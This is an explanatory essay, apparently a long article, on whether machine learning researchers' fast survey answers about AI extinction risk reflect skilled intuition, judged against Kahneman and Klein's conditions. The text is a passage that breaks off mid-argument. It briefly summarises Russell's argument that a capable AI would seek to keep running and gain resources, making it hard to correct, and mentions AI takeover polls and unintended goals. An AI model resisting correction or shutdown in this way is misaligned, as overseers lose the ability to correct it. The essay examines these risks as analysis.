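# Do machine learning researchers' quick judgments about AI catastrophe count as expert intuition?

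## What is a quick judgment about AI catastrophe, and why does its origin matter?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, without a programmer writing out the rules. Almost everything now called AI comes from it. Survey organisers, journalists and campaigners ask the people who build these programs whether AI that outperforms humans could cause a disaster for the whole species. The question is outside the researchers' daily work, and their answers circulate as evidence of what the experts think.

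Some of the replies come very fast. For example, a researcher who trains image models, programs that recognise or generate pictures, might be filling in a survey about the future of AI. After several questions about when machines will be able to do various tasks, she reaches one about human extinction, to be answered with a percentage. She types 5 and moves to the next page a few seconds later.

The researcher is imaginary, but the question comes from a real survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of their 2,778 respondents how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The whole questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, according to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, so respondents have little time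 for each question.

On a working day, our researcher gathers and cleans images and changes the design of a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. She then trains the network, which tunes those numbers, and checks whether it beats last month's result on a standard test. If it does, she writes a paper. She may be very good at this difficult work, but it gives her no particular occasion to think about extinction. Some of her colleagues study the dangers of advanced AI full time and others have argued about them over lunch, but she may have done neither.

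Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or comparably severe, lasting harm. Surveys define it slightly differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) gave respondents five possible outcomes, the worst of which was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". AI Impacts used a longer phrase that mentions disempowerment, to include futures where some people survive but humanity is effectively finished. The group concedes that the answers leave unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction.

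*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) includes one of several versions of the case for worry, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which starts with the difficulty of writing down what people value. A machine that pursues an incomplete objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to some extreme. A capable enough machine, whatever its task, also has reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, which would make it hard to correct. Critics reply, among other things, that engineers would catch such faults in weaker systems first, or that real systems do not pursue objectives so single-mindedly. Working out which side is right takes some reading.

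Our researcher's 5 will end up in an opinion count, meaning a survey, poll or list of signatures that people use as evidence of what experts believe. These counts take different forms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one round of a monthly panel that includes AI scientists, economists and practised forecasters. Two open letters on AI safety drew wide attention in 2023, and most of the signatories had not written the text they signed. In a simple tally of any of these, each person adds one, however she came by her opinion.

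### Three routes to the same number

The 5 could have come about in at least three ways, and from outside they look identical.

A quick judgment about AI catastrophe might be skilled intuition, a fast judgment that works by recognizing patterns learned from experience. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career on its failures and Klein on its successes. Simon's definition has two steps: a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something stored in memory, and the stored information supplies the answer. Their examples include nurses in neonatal intensive care who could pick out infants with a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not describe how they did it.

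Our researcher surely has some expert intuitions. She can glance at the error curve of a failing training run and know that the learning rate, the size of the steps in which the network adjusts itself, is too high. She has watched many runs fail this way, and each time she changed the setting, she soon found out whether she was right. For her answer of 5 to be the same kind of intuition, something in the extinction question would have to be a cue she had met before, and her memory would have to connect it with what happened next.

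Or the number might come from a mental shortcut. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. When asked to guess her grade point average, most people report that a figure comes to mind at once, and it is about as impressive as reading at four. But early reading predicts final grades only weakly, so a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's. People have judged how precocious Julie was and chosen a grade point average to match. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, which means unknowingly answering an easier question in place of a hard one.

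A researcher asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction may instead answer an easier question, such as whether the idea sounds like science fiction, whether the models on their own machine seem dangerous, or how alarming the last article they read about it was. We can only guess which of these, if any, a given researcher answers. The first two would tend to produce a low estimate, and the last could produce a high one. Technical training doesn't reliably protect people from poor intuitive judgments. Kahneman and Klein describe an early experiment in which sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for realistic studies by intuition. They chose badly, ignoring rules they certainly knew.

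A shortcut can still produce a good answer. Kahneman and Klein say that intuitions of this kind are often useful, though less trustworthy than those rooted in specific experience. If our researcher answered 5% because of how far-fetched the question sounded, 5% may still be about right, but her answer would be poor evidence that it is.

A third possibility, which has little to do with intuition, is that she is recalling a conclusion she reasoned her way to earlier. Suppose that four years ago she read Russell and his critics, argued with a colleague for most of a winter, changed her mind twice and settled on about one in twenty. Now she types the 5 in three seconds because she already knows what she thinks, and the survey records only her recall of the answer, not the reasoning that led to it. *Attitudes as Object-Evaluation Associations of Varying Strength* (Fazio, 2007) describes an attitude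 as a link in memory between a thing and an overall judgment of it. When the link is strong, mentioning the thing brings the judgment to mind, whether or not the person is trying to recall it. Some of these judgments come from careful reasoning about whether the information behind them was sound.

Psychologists disagree about how often people answer survey questions by retrieving a judgment they already hold. Koriat and Adiv (2011) describe two positions. The traditional view is that people hold fairly stable attitudes and retrieve them when needed. The other view, which has been gaining popularity, is that people construct a judgment on the spot from whatever information is accessible. Fazio's account allows for both by placing people along a continuum. At one end, the judgment comes to mind automatically. At the other, people have no judgment in memory because the subject is new to them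 or has never mattered to them, but a researcher in this position still has to give the survey an answer.

Answers formed on the spot should be unstable. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) starts from two old problems in opinion research: the same people give different answers at different times, and trivial changes to a questionnaire change what they say. This gives an outsider a rough way to tell where an answer came from. If our researcher says 5% this month and 20% the next, and only the wording of the question has changed, she probably had no settled view to report. A stable answer is weaker evidence of its origin, because stored judgments can come from many sources. Fazio lists emotional conditioning and passive association alongside reasoning. Someone who laughed off an article about killer robots in 2015, and has repeated that judgment ever since,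 will retrieve it as quickly and consistently as someone who spent a winter studying the arguments.

The useful definitions depend on whether the person ever worked through the arguments, not on how quickly she answers or whether she answers from memory. A snap judgment is an immediate answer from someone who has never worked through the arguments. The man with the killer robots is still making one ten years later. A considered judgment is an answer that someone reached after studying the main arguments and objections, even if she later reports it in a couple of seconds. An engaged researcher is one who has studied the arguments about catastrophic risk, whatever she concluded.

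People can meet that last condition, engaging with the arguments, without coming away worried. A researcher who read Russell closely, thought the argument failed and answers 0 has made a considered judgment, while one who answers 50 because a film frightened him has made a snap judgment. Many respondents will fall somewhere in between, having read an article or two and half-remembering a conversation. Someone who has never met the arguments does not reach a considered judgment just by puzzling over the question for ten minutes.

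Asking people which kind of answer they are giving is of limited use, because they can report how much they have read but are much less able to report where a hunch came from. Kahneman and Klein hold that no subjective marker separates a correct intuition from one that a poor shortcut produced. They also hold that confidence is a bad guide, because it often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. A few weak considerations that all point the same way can leave a person feeling very sure. Our researcher may therefore feel as certain about extinction as she does about the learning rate, but be justified only about the learning rate. Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition instead by whether the environment is regular enough to learn from and whether the person has had the chance to learn it.

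### Donald Michie's poll

People were collecting such judgments by February 1973, when Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, published a poll in *Nature*. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes the respondents as sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question concerned the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

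*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) dates Michie's poll three decades before any other known survey about human-level AI. Michie wrote that forecasting lacked an objective basis, and that one could only record "samples of subjective opinion".

His article also doesn't say how many people answered the takeover question, so "about half" might mean thirty scientists or fifteen. The answer options are words without probabilities, and one person's "substantial" could be another's 5%. The poll's question about how many years it would take to build a machine with adult human intelligence is better documented, but its results are also unclear. Müller and Bostrom list them as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for longer than that. These add up to 62, which looks much more like a head count from sixty-seven people than a set of percentages.

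AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie's article gives little detail about its method, and leaves open whether he ran the poll himself. Powell's (2023) archival study, *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, traces the questionnaire to a meeting that Michie organised in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, where ten men, most of them machine intelligence researchers, spent five days discussing the social implications of their work. Michie gave the participants two copies, one for the first day and one for the last. Whether or not he intended it, this made it possible to compare their answers before and after days of argument. The sixty-seven scientists received the same questionnaire later, and Michie's article does not separate their answers by how much thought went into them.

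It was possible to think about AI catastrophe in 1972. Michie's reading for the meeting included a 1966 paper on ultraintelligent machines by Jack Good, his friend from the codebreaking years, who raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. The group's list of dangers included losing control of systems too complex to understand. Even so, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, declared it "too early to speculate". Powell considers such pleas disingenuous, because the people making them were speculating themselves, and attributes them partly to fear for research funding. This complicates the three routes, since a person may also give the answer that suits her position. Unlike a public letter, an anonymous survey removes some of the temptation to do this.

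Some of the scientists who answered "negligible" may have read Good and found him unconvincing, while others may have first met the idea on the survey form and thought it silly. Those who answered "substantial" could have been just as mixed. Modern surveys are far larger and much better documented, but a percentage doesn't show how the respondent arrived at it any more than Michie's adjectives did. Do machine learning researchers' fast answers about catastrophe meet the conditions for skilled intuition? If they don't, how much should a quick dismissal count in a tally of expert opinion, and should a quick agreement count for any more?

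## When can an expert's quick judgment be trusted?

Kahneman and Klein argued for about six years to work out a test of whether a judgment like our researcher's 5 could be skilled intuition. Klein writes in *Conversations With Kahneman*, a tribute, that Kahneman had sought out an opponent. Each man at first tried to persuade the other, but both soon gave up. Much of their disagreement arose because they had learned about expertise from different kinds of professionals.

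### Fire commanders and clinical psychologists

Researchers in Klein's tradition, naturalistic decision making, study experienced people at work. The tradition grew out of research on chess. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot showed that grandmasters generally spot the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often don't consider the best moves at all. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns of pieces. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment by Chase and Simon in which players looked briefly at a board and then recalled the position. Masters recalled positions from real games more accurately than novices did, but they lost this advantage when the pieces were placed at random, so their memories were ordinary except when it came to chess.

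In the 1980s Klein interviewed fire commanders, who make life-and-death decisions in seconds. He recalled in *Insight* (2011) that the first, who had sixteen years in the job, told him he couldn't think of a single decision he had ever made. The commander said he just followed procedures, but when Klein asked to see the manual, he said there wasn't one.

Another commander described an ordinary house fire. He saw smoke at the back, assumed it was a kitchen fire and sent a crew in through the house with a hose. Klein asked why he hadn't kept everyone outside and sprayed water through a back window. The commander replied that this would have driven the fire further into the house. He did have a choice, but long experience had made the answer so obvious that he didn't notice choosing.

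Fire commanders usually came up with only one option, though Klein's team had expected them to compare two. When a commander recognises the kind of fire he is looking at, a plan comes to mind at the same time. He then imagines carrying it out, and if he foresees a problem, he adjusts the plan or moves on to the next most plausible one. This second step is deliberate, so even these gut decisions include a check.

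This mental check can also fail. One commander, trying to lift a semi-conscious woman off the supports of a highway sign, imagined and rejected several methods before choosing a ladder belt, which he could see nothing wrong with. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was so slender that she slid through. She survived because a second crew had raised a ladder from the road below.

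Kahneman's tradition, the study of heuristics (mental shortcuts) and biases, began with less impressive experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians, mostly clinical psychologists, had predicted such things as academic success or violent behaviour. Simple statistical formulas beat them in almost every case, using only part of the information the clinicians had. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from their personality test scores, then built a formula that imitated how each clinician weighed the scores. On new patients, the formulas nearly always did better than the clinicians they imitated, because people often give different answers when they see the same scores again and a formula doesn't.

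Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After the field tests and an interview, he would feel that he knew the candidate and could predict the candidate's performance in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman used the term "illusion of validity" for the unjustified confidence that often comes with a judgment about an individual case.

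As Shanteau (1992) had already argued in *Competence in experts*, both traditions' pictures of the expert were correct but incomplete. Researchers still had to explain what fire commanders have that clinical psychologists lack.

### The two conditions

Kahneman and Klein start from Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". If he is right, skilled intuition requires something in the situation to recognise and a person who has had the chance to learn to recognise it.

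The first condition is therefore a high-validity environment, meaning one with stable links between cues a person can notice and what happens next. The person doesn't have to be able to name the cues. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first, but researchers identified a range of cues by going through particular cases with them in detail. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, which is good evidence that the first group had been recognising real signs of infection. The researchers also turned the findings into a training programme.

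By contrast, a stock picker can learn very little from experience, even if she practices for twenty years and sees the results every day. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

Experts also fail at long-range political forecasting, though it took a large study to show this. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts of political and economic events, and by 2005 he had found that the experts did no better over the long term than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to an unpredictable environment rather than to the experts. They ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could say how.

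Kahneman and Klein call the forecasting task in Tetlock's study "simply impossible", which may be a little strong. Elsewhere they say more cautiously that such forecasts come from a zero-validity environment "to a good approximation". According to Collins's notes on Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts, who averaged twelve years in their field, barely beat a rule of giving each of three outcomes a 33 per cent chance, but they did beat Berkeley undergraduates. The experts evidently knew something the students didn't, although reading a newspaper seems to have been enough to learn it, and extra years of experience didn't set the better forecasters apart.

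A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Poker is one example, since even the best players lose plenty of hands. If a player bets at even money whenever she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, she will lose about four bets in ten and still make money over time. The regularities she has learned are statistical, so practice improves her ability to find favourable bets. We therefore can't dismiss an expert's intuition just because the subject is uncertain, or because the expert answers with a probability.

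Validity also comes in degrees. A review of 136 studies, mainly in clinical psychology and medicine, compared human judgments with formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the humans in only 8, and the two were about equal in 65. People with enough experience and feedback generally find a cue when it is simple and strong. Many of the tasks in the review offered only weak cues, which a formula can use consistently and a person can't, though even the formulas were often wrong. Kahneman and Klein therefore don't take the results as proof that clinicians are foolish.

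The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which means prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". The amount of practice needed varies by skill. Chess masters need about 10,000 hours, while a small child learns to tell dogs from cats after far fewer than a thousand examples. Larrick and Feiler point out that researchers got the 10,000-hour figure by adding up the practice of people who were already experts, so it describes gifted people who kept going. Some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000 hours, while others stop improving because their practice no longer challenges them.

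Someone can fail to meet this second condition even in a perfectly regular environment. Fire obeys the same physics in a skyscraper as in a kitchen, but firefighters have had no chance to learn about a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding on the structural supports has unexpected damage.

Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee skill. Kahneman and Klein say that expert intuition will eventually develop in people with enough talent if the cues and the feedback are good. Baseball scouts don't fit this claim well. They had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, yet they often overlooked important variables and paid too much attention to how a player looked. This is another example of attribute substitution. Even a scout who has watched thousands of games can, when his club asks whether a young man will be a good ballplayer, answer the much easier question of whether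 he looks like one.

### When experience misleads

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a doctor at a New York hospital in the early twentieth century. The doctor was known for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt the tongues of patients on the ward and announced who would fall ill. His predictions were always correct because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid.

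Judged by his record, this doctor looks like an excellent expert. He had plenty of practice, the feedback came soon enough, and his predictions came true. Each new case would have made him, and anyone tracking his accuracy, more confident that he could predict illness from a patient's tongue. To discover the problem, someone had to ask why the patients were falling ill.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked environment, a setting where misleading feedback teaches people wrong intuitions. Hogarth and his co-authors sometimes also use the term for settings where feedback is poor or missing. The narrower meaning is worth keeping separate because misleading feedback gives people like the typhoid doctor good reason to think they have learned something, when people with no feedback might suspect they haven't learned much.

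Hogarth and colleagues explain wickedness by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where she uses what she has learned. Their example is a personnel manager who hires people on the strength of a test. If the new applicants resemble the old ones and she saw how all the old ones turned out, the environment is kind, even if luck affects the results. Usually she never learns how the rejected applicants would have done, and if the company gives her recruits its best mentors, they may do well whatever their scores. The pool of applicants may also change without her noticing. The two settings can differ without any action on her part, for instance when someone asks her for a prediction beyond the range of what she has observed.

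*Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes the same trap in sport. Selected athletes get the coaching, funding and starting places, while those left out often lose what they would need to prove the selectors wrong.

A larger sample reduces random error, but it may not correct a systematic mismatch like these. The manager could hire for thirty years and become steadily more confident in their judgment. Hogarth and colleagues also note that predictions can be worse in a kind but very noisy environment than in some wicked ones.

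Their framework is mainly a classification, but Hogarth and Emre Soyer had earlier run experiments directly relevant to it. Participants watched simulated outcomes one after another before answering probability problems that people typically get wrong, and their answers became quite accurate. This supports the general claim that the quality of experience limits the quality of intuition, although the experimenters could build the simulations only because they already knew the correct probabilities.

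### Being an expert at part of a job

Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many professions and found that experienced people performed well in some and badly in others. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists of both kinds of profession as follows.

| Performance of experienced professionals | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
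| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| On both lists | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau thought the split depended on characteristics of the task, including predictable outcomes, experience and good feedback, the same factors that Kahneman and Klein settled on. He added that it helps if what the expert is judging doesn't change. Prestige and years of education don't explain the split, since livestock judges do well and court judges do badly.

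The professions on both lists are good at some of their tasks and poor at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the norm. An auditor may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, but much less so with soft data such as signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein got this example from private correspondence with Shanteau, so it is better as an illustration than as a finding. A firmer example is that weather forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail. A financial analyst may be a good judge of whether a company will prosper but have no skill at telling whether its shares are cheap.

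The question of whether someone is an expert is therefore too broad. Physicists, for example, are listed among the good performers because of how they perform in physics. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, argue that expert performance should be assessed on the specific tasks a job involves, not by general characteristics that are supposed to apply everywhere. Larrick and Feiler report that superior performance in one area transfers very little to others.

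Professionals and the people who consult them find it hard to tell where the professionals' skill ends. Kahneman was most interested in people who use knowledge from one task to attempt another. An intelligence analyst, for example, may become confident because she knows a great deal about a conflict and gets ample feedback on her short-term judgments about it. When she makes long-term judgments, the feedback is too slow, sparse and ambiguous to reduce that confidence much. Klein's experts seemed to know their limits better. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically resist giving opinions outside their area, perhaps because their mistakes are obvious and have direct consequences.

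Even in work like that, the limits of an expert's skill can be surprising. Klein tells the story of Doug Harrington, a Navy flying instructor who was very good at landing F-4 jets on aircraft carriers. When he moved to a different plane, the A-6, he lined up its nose with the centre of the runway as he always had. The officer guiding him in kept telling him to come right, but the plane looked perfectly lined up to Harrington, so he ignored the instruction. He botched all six landings that day and nearly lost his flying career.

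The officer visited Harrington that night and asked about the seats. In the F-4, Harrington had sat in line with the nose. The A-6 seated two people side by side, which put his head about a foot and a half to one side, so when the nose looked lined up to him, it was pointing the wrong way. Knowing this, he landed without trouble the next day.

### Why confidence doesn't settle it

Harrington felt sure, and the typhoid doctor presumably did too. A judgment based on real skill feels no different to the person making it. Kahneman and Klein suggest this is because experts are good at noticing when something in the outside world breaks a familiar pattern but have no comparable ability to notice where their own judgments come from.

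Even a simple question can prompt a compelling wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Almost everyone thinks of ten cents, but that would make the total $1.20. The right answer is five cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get it wrong, as do as many as 90 per cent at somewhat less selective universities, although checking the answer takes a few seconds.

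Outside influences on a judgment can be just as hard to notice. If an experimenter first asks whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people think of Mercedes and BMWs. If the figure is $30,000, they are more likely to think of Volkswagens. When the two groups then estimate the average price, their answers should differ by about $35,000. Psychologists call this anchoring. People affected by it are quite confident in their estimates and deny that the first question made any difference.

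Larrick and Feiler estimate that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 per cent of the time. In a joint interview with Klein for McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that a leader who takes a reckless gamble and wins will remember it as wise, and so will everyone watching. Listeners who judge an expert's accuracy by her confidence are therefore relying on her own assessment of her accuracy, which is unreliable.

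Speed and knowledge are no better as clues to whether an expert's judgment can be trusted. In *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, Thomas and Lawrence (2018) discuss the process–performance paradox, in which people in some fields have expert-level knowledge and make fast decisions but don't perform any better for it. They point to fields where outcomes are hard to measure and feedback is poor.

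### What the two men still disagreed about

Klein later called the paper's subtitle, *A Failure to Disagree*, "somewhat misleading", because he and Kahneman had "disagreed all the time". His complaints are mostly about emphasis. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making* (2015), he objects that researchers in Kahneman's tradition mainly test people with no relevant experience, and try to debunk experts instead of finding out what they know. But he still says there that intuition deserves trust only when it reflects repeated experience with reliable feedback, and he repeats these conditions in his 2024 tribute. Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus that expertise in decision making develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

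Klein and Kahneman's remaining disagreement is about unusual cases. Klein conceded in a McKinsey Quarterly interview that most corporate decisions don't meet the standard of high validity, but he thought they had enough structure for executives' intuitions to be worth hearing. Kahneman was warier of intuitions about problems that were unique or nearly so. Klein has since written that the repetitions needn't be exact, as long as there are enough for a person to form patterns and prototypes. That seems right, since no two fires are identical. Neither man says how different a new case can be before the old patterns stop applying, and for an unprecedented event that question matters more than the points they agreed on.

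Klein and Kahneman also differed over what to do with an intuition. Klein told the interviewers that nobody should simply act on a gut feeling, but that people should treat it as an important data point and deliberately evaluate it. Kahneman preferred to delay intuition as long as possible. In *Deciding, Fast and Slow with Daniel Kahneman*, a conversation that Duke published, he recommended breaking a problem into parts, assessing each independently, and only then using intuition.

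Some evidence suggests that this kind of discipline can worsen real experts' judgments. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Novices did better if they first read a list of everything visible in the picture. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, apparently because they already knew where to look and the irrelevant details distracted them.

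### What it means to fail the test

Suppose a stockbroker has a strong feeling that a certain share will fall. She fails the first condition, so her feeling gives us no reason to expect a fall. It gives us no reason to expect a rise either, because brokers' hunches aren't wrong more often than chance. We should keep whatever view of the share we had before she spoke.

Showing that an expert's hunch has no skill behind it removes one reason to believe the hunch, but doesn't show that the hunch is wrong. People often overlook this. If a broker with no skill at predicting prices feels that a share will fall, it may still fall, and there may be excellent reasons to expect this that have nothing to do with the broker's feeling.

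A hunch that comes from a shortcut may also do better than chance. Someone asked which of two foreign cities is larger can pick the one she has heard of, and she will often be right, because people talk more about large cities. Hogarth and colleagues explain that this shortcut works when what people remember is correlated with what they are trying to predict. Klein thinks his opponents have undersold such shortcuts and says we would be "hamstrung" without them. To judge a particular shortcut, though, we have to know which easier question the person answered and how well its answer predicts the right one, which we can check for the cities by looking up their populations.

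## Does the question of AI catastrophe meet those conditions?

Kahneman and Klein's paper doesn't discuss AI. Three years later, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew on it in *How We’re Predicting AI* to argue that they did not expect AI experts to be good at predicting when a machine would match human thinking. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated this argument in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* before going through five well-known predictions.

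Both papers rely on a list that Shanteau published with his 1992 review of the professions. It has ten pairs of opposite features, one typical of tasks that experts tend to do well and the other of tasks they tend to do badly. The list rates tasks regardless of who does them, which makes sense if the task matters more than the person. That seems to be true in weather forecasting. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared temperature and precipitation forecasts and found that the two tasks differed much more than the forecasters did.

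Shanteau counted the task as only one of five components of an expert's competence. Someone might still be good at a task with every unfavourable feature, but we would need a separate reason to think so.

### Ten features of a task

Armstrong and colleagues found only one clearly favourable feature in predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, which is that people expect and allow errors. They called the rest "daunting" and worried most about feedback. Someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would come in 2030 has to wait forty years to find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala write that most AI experts get no feedback on such predictions and have to rely on "untested impressions".

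They also distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that will get done if enough people and money go into it, and project managers can often predict how long it will take, at least for projects other than their own. Nobody can predict as well when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century mathematical problem that was still unsolved when they wrote, despite a great deal of research. If human-level AI depends on ideas nobody has had yet, years of experience with grind won't help a researcher predict when it will arrive.

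Armstrong and colleagues based this conclusion on the nature of the task, before examining their database of past predictions. They did not rate the ten features individually, so the timeline answers below are reconstructed from their remarks. The answers on catastrophic risk extend the same test.

| Experts do better when | When will human-level AI arrive? | Will advanced AI cause a catastrophe? |
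|---|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | No, the field keeps changing | Same |
| They judge things rather than behaviour | Unclear | Worse: the behaviour of machines, companies and governments |
| They agree on what they are looking at | No, they dispute what counts as human-level | Same: they dispute what counts as a warning sign |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Partly, if trends in computing continue | Worse: no record of past cases to extend |
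| People expect some errors | Yes | Worse: one error could be final |
| The task repeats | No, though smaller milestones do | Same |
| Feedback is available | Late, with some along the way | Worse: none on the outcome itself |
| Objective analysis is possible | In part | Worse: only for some parts of the question |
| The problem breaks into parts | Yes | Same |
| Decision aids are common | No | Same |

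Forecasting AI timelines already suited expert judgment poorly, and forecasting catastrophe looks worse on about half the criteria in the table. Armstrong and Sotala weren't sure whether a prediction about human-level AI concerned a thing or its behaviour. A prediction about catastrophe almost certainly concerns behaviour, and it has to cover what people do as well as what machines do. Many of the professions that did badly in Shanteau's review, such as psychiatry and personnel selection, also have to predict what people will do.

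The row on errors changes most. A forecaster whose timeline is off by ten years can revise it and do better next time. If AI does cause extinction, nobody who called the risk negligible will survive to learn from the mistake. A survey respondent can also be wrong without consequence, since nobody will check her number or hold it against her, but this means she gets no feedback to learn from.

The most hopeful row is the one about breaking the problem into parts. Armstrong and colleagues thought an individual expert could improve on the field's poor prospects this way, and there have been attempts to help experts do it. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried out "conditional trees", a way of generating forecasting questions, on the risks of advanced AI. It interviewed 24 people, most with relevant expertise. Our researcher, who quickly typed a 5, had no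 such help and didn't break the question into parts.

### Five judgments inside one number

If she had done so, she might have ended up with five separate judgments. She needs to judge when systems of a given ability will arrive, whether training will give them goals that nobody intended, whether developers would notice and correct this, whether such systems could do irreversible harm, and how institutions would respond. The table lists these alongside her hunch about the learning rate.

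| Judgment | Cues | Cases she has seen | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the learning rate too high? | The error curve | Hundreds of runs or more | Minutes to days, and clear |
| When will systems of a given ability arrive? | Test scores, computing power, spending | Many earlier milestones | Months to decades; clear for a named test, disputed for "human-level" |
| Will training give them unintended goals? | Odd behaviour in current models | Many cases of odd behaviour, few that clearly involve a goal | Quick on behaviour, unclear on goals |
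| Would developers notice and correct this? | Faults caught before and after release | Many faults that someone found | Quick on faults found, none on faults missed |
| Could such systems do irreversible harm? | Tests of dangerous abilities, accidents with other technologies | None on this scale | None before the harm |
| How would institutions respond? | Laws, company policies, past crises | A few, mostly through the news | Years, and ambiguous |

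When the researcher chooses a learning rate, she soon finds out whether she was right, and if a colleague doubts her, they can try both settings on the same data. Failed runs cost money but do no lasting damage, so she has been able to collect many of them. None of the five judgments about catastrophe has all of these advantages.

Predictions about timing come closest to meeting the conditions, because people make dated predictions about AI and others later score them. *2025 in AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scores forecasts whose deadlines had passed. One of its verdicts includes the remark that AI can "perhaps" pass a reading comprehension task, so it isn't always clear whether a forecast was right, even after its deadline. A researcher could still learn something by scoring her own short-range predictions, but it is uncertain how much that would help with forecasts twenty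 years out.

A machine learning researcher has more experience than most people with something like unintended goals. She has probably spent afternoons tracking down faults such as a network that was meant to recognise cows but learned to recognise the grass they stand on. She knows well that training can produce something other than what the programmer wanted. But recent model failures give her only partial feedback on whether a much more capable system would end up pursuing an unwanted aim from one situation to the next.

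A machine learning researcher sees only the faults that someone found, just as the personnel manager sees only the applicants she hired. A fault that nobody has noticed looks the same to the researcher as no fault, so she can learn little from a long list of repairs about what proportion of faults get repaired.

Irreversible harm is even harder to learn to predict. Kahneman and Klein describe picking out the few borrowers who will default on a loan as a low-validity task, because defaults are so uncommon, and they recommend leaving it to a formula. But loan officers do see some borrowers default, while no machine learning researcher has seen AI cause anything like extinction, so researchers can't have learned what tends to come before it.

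Using a formula doesn't solve the problem either. Kahneman and Klein say that building one requires a body of similar cases and an outcome that can be measured reliably. Banks have thousands of old loans to work from, but there is no comparable set of past cases for AI catastrophe that would show how much weight each warning sign deserves.

A guess about how governments would handle a dangerous AI system in 2040 is much like the long-range political forecasts that Tetlock collected, and machine learning researchers have no more expertise in politics than a newspaper reader does.

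Together, these judgments have a large effect on the final estimate. Suppose that catastrophe requires all five to go badly, and that each has a 55 per cent chance of doing so if the earlier ones have. Multiplying the five chances gives about 5 per cent, which is our researcher's answer. The result would be about 1 per cent if each chance were 40 per cent, and about 17 per cent if each were 70 per cent. To choose 5 per cent over 1 or 17 per cent by feel, she would have to distinguish a 55 per cent chance from a 40 or 70 per cent chance on matters where she has seldom or never learned the answer.

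The multiplication shouldn't be taken as an estimate, because splitting the question into more steps tends to make the product smaller, and some routes to catastrophe may skip a step. For example, a system with no unintended goals might do irreversible harm because a person told it to.

### Why quiet years teach little

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the surveys ask about, so a scientist who chose "negligible" in Michie's poll could point to more than fifty years without one. That sounds like a strong record, which would be a reason to give the scientist's intuition some respect.

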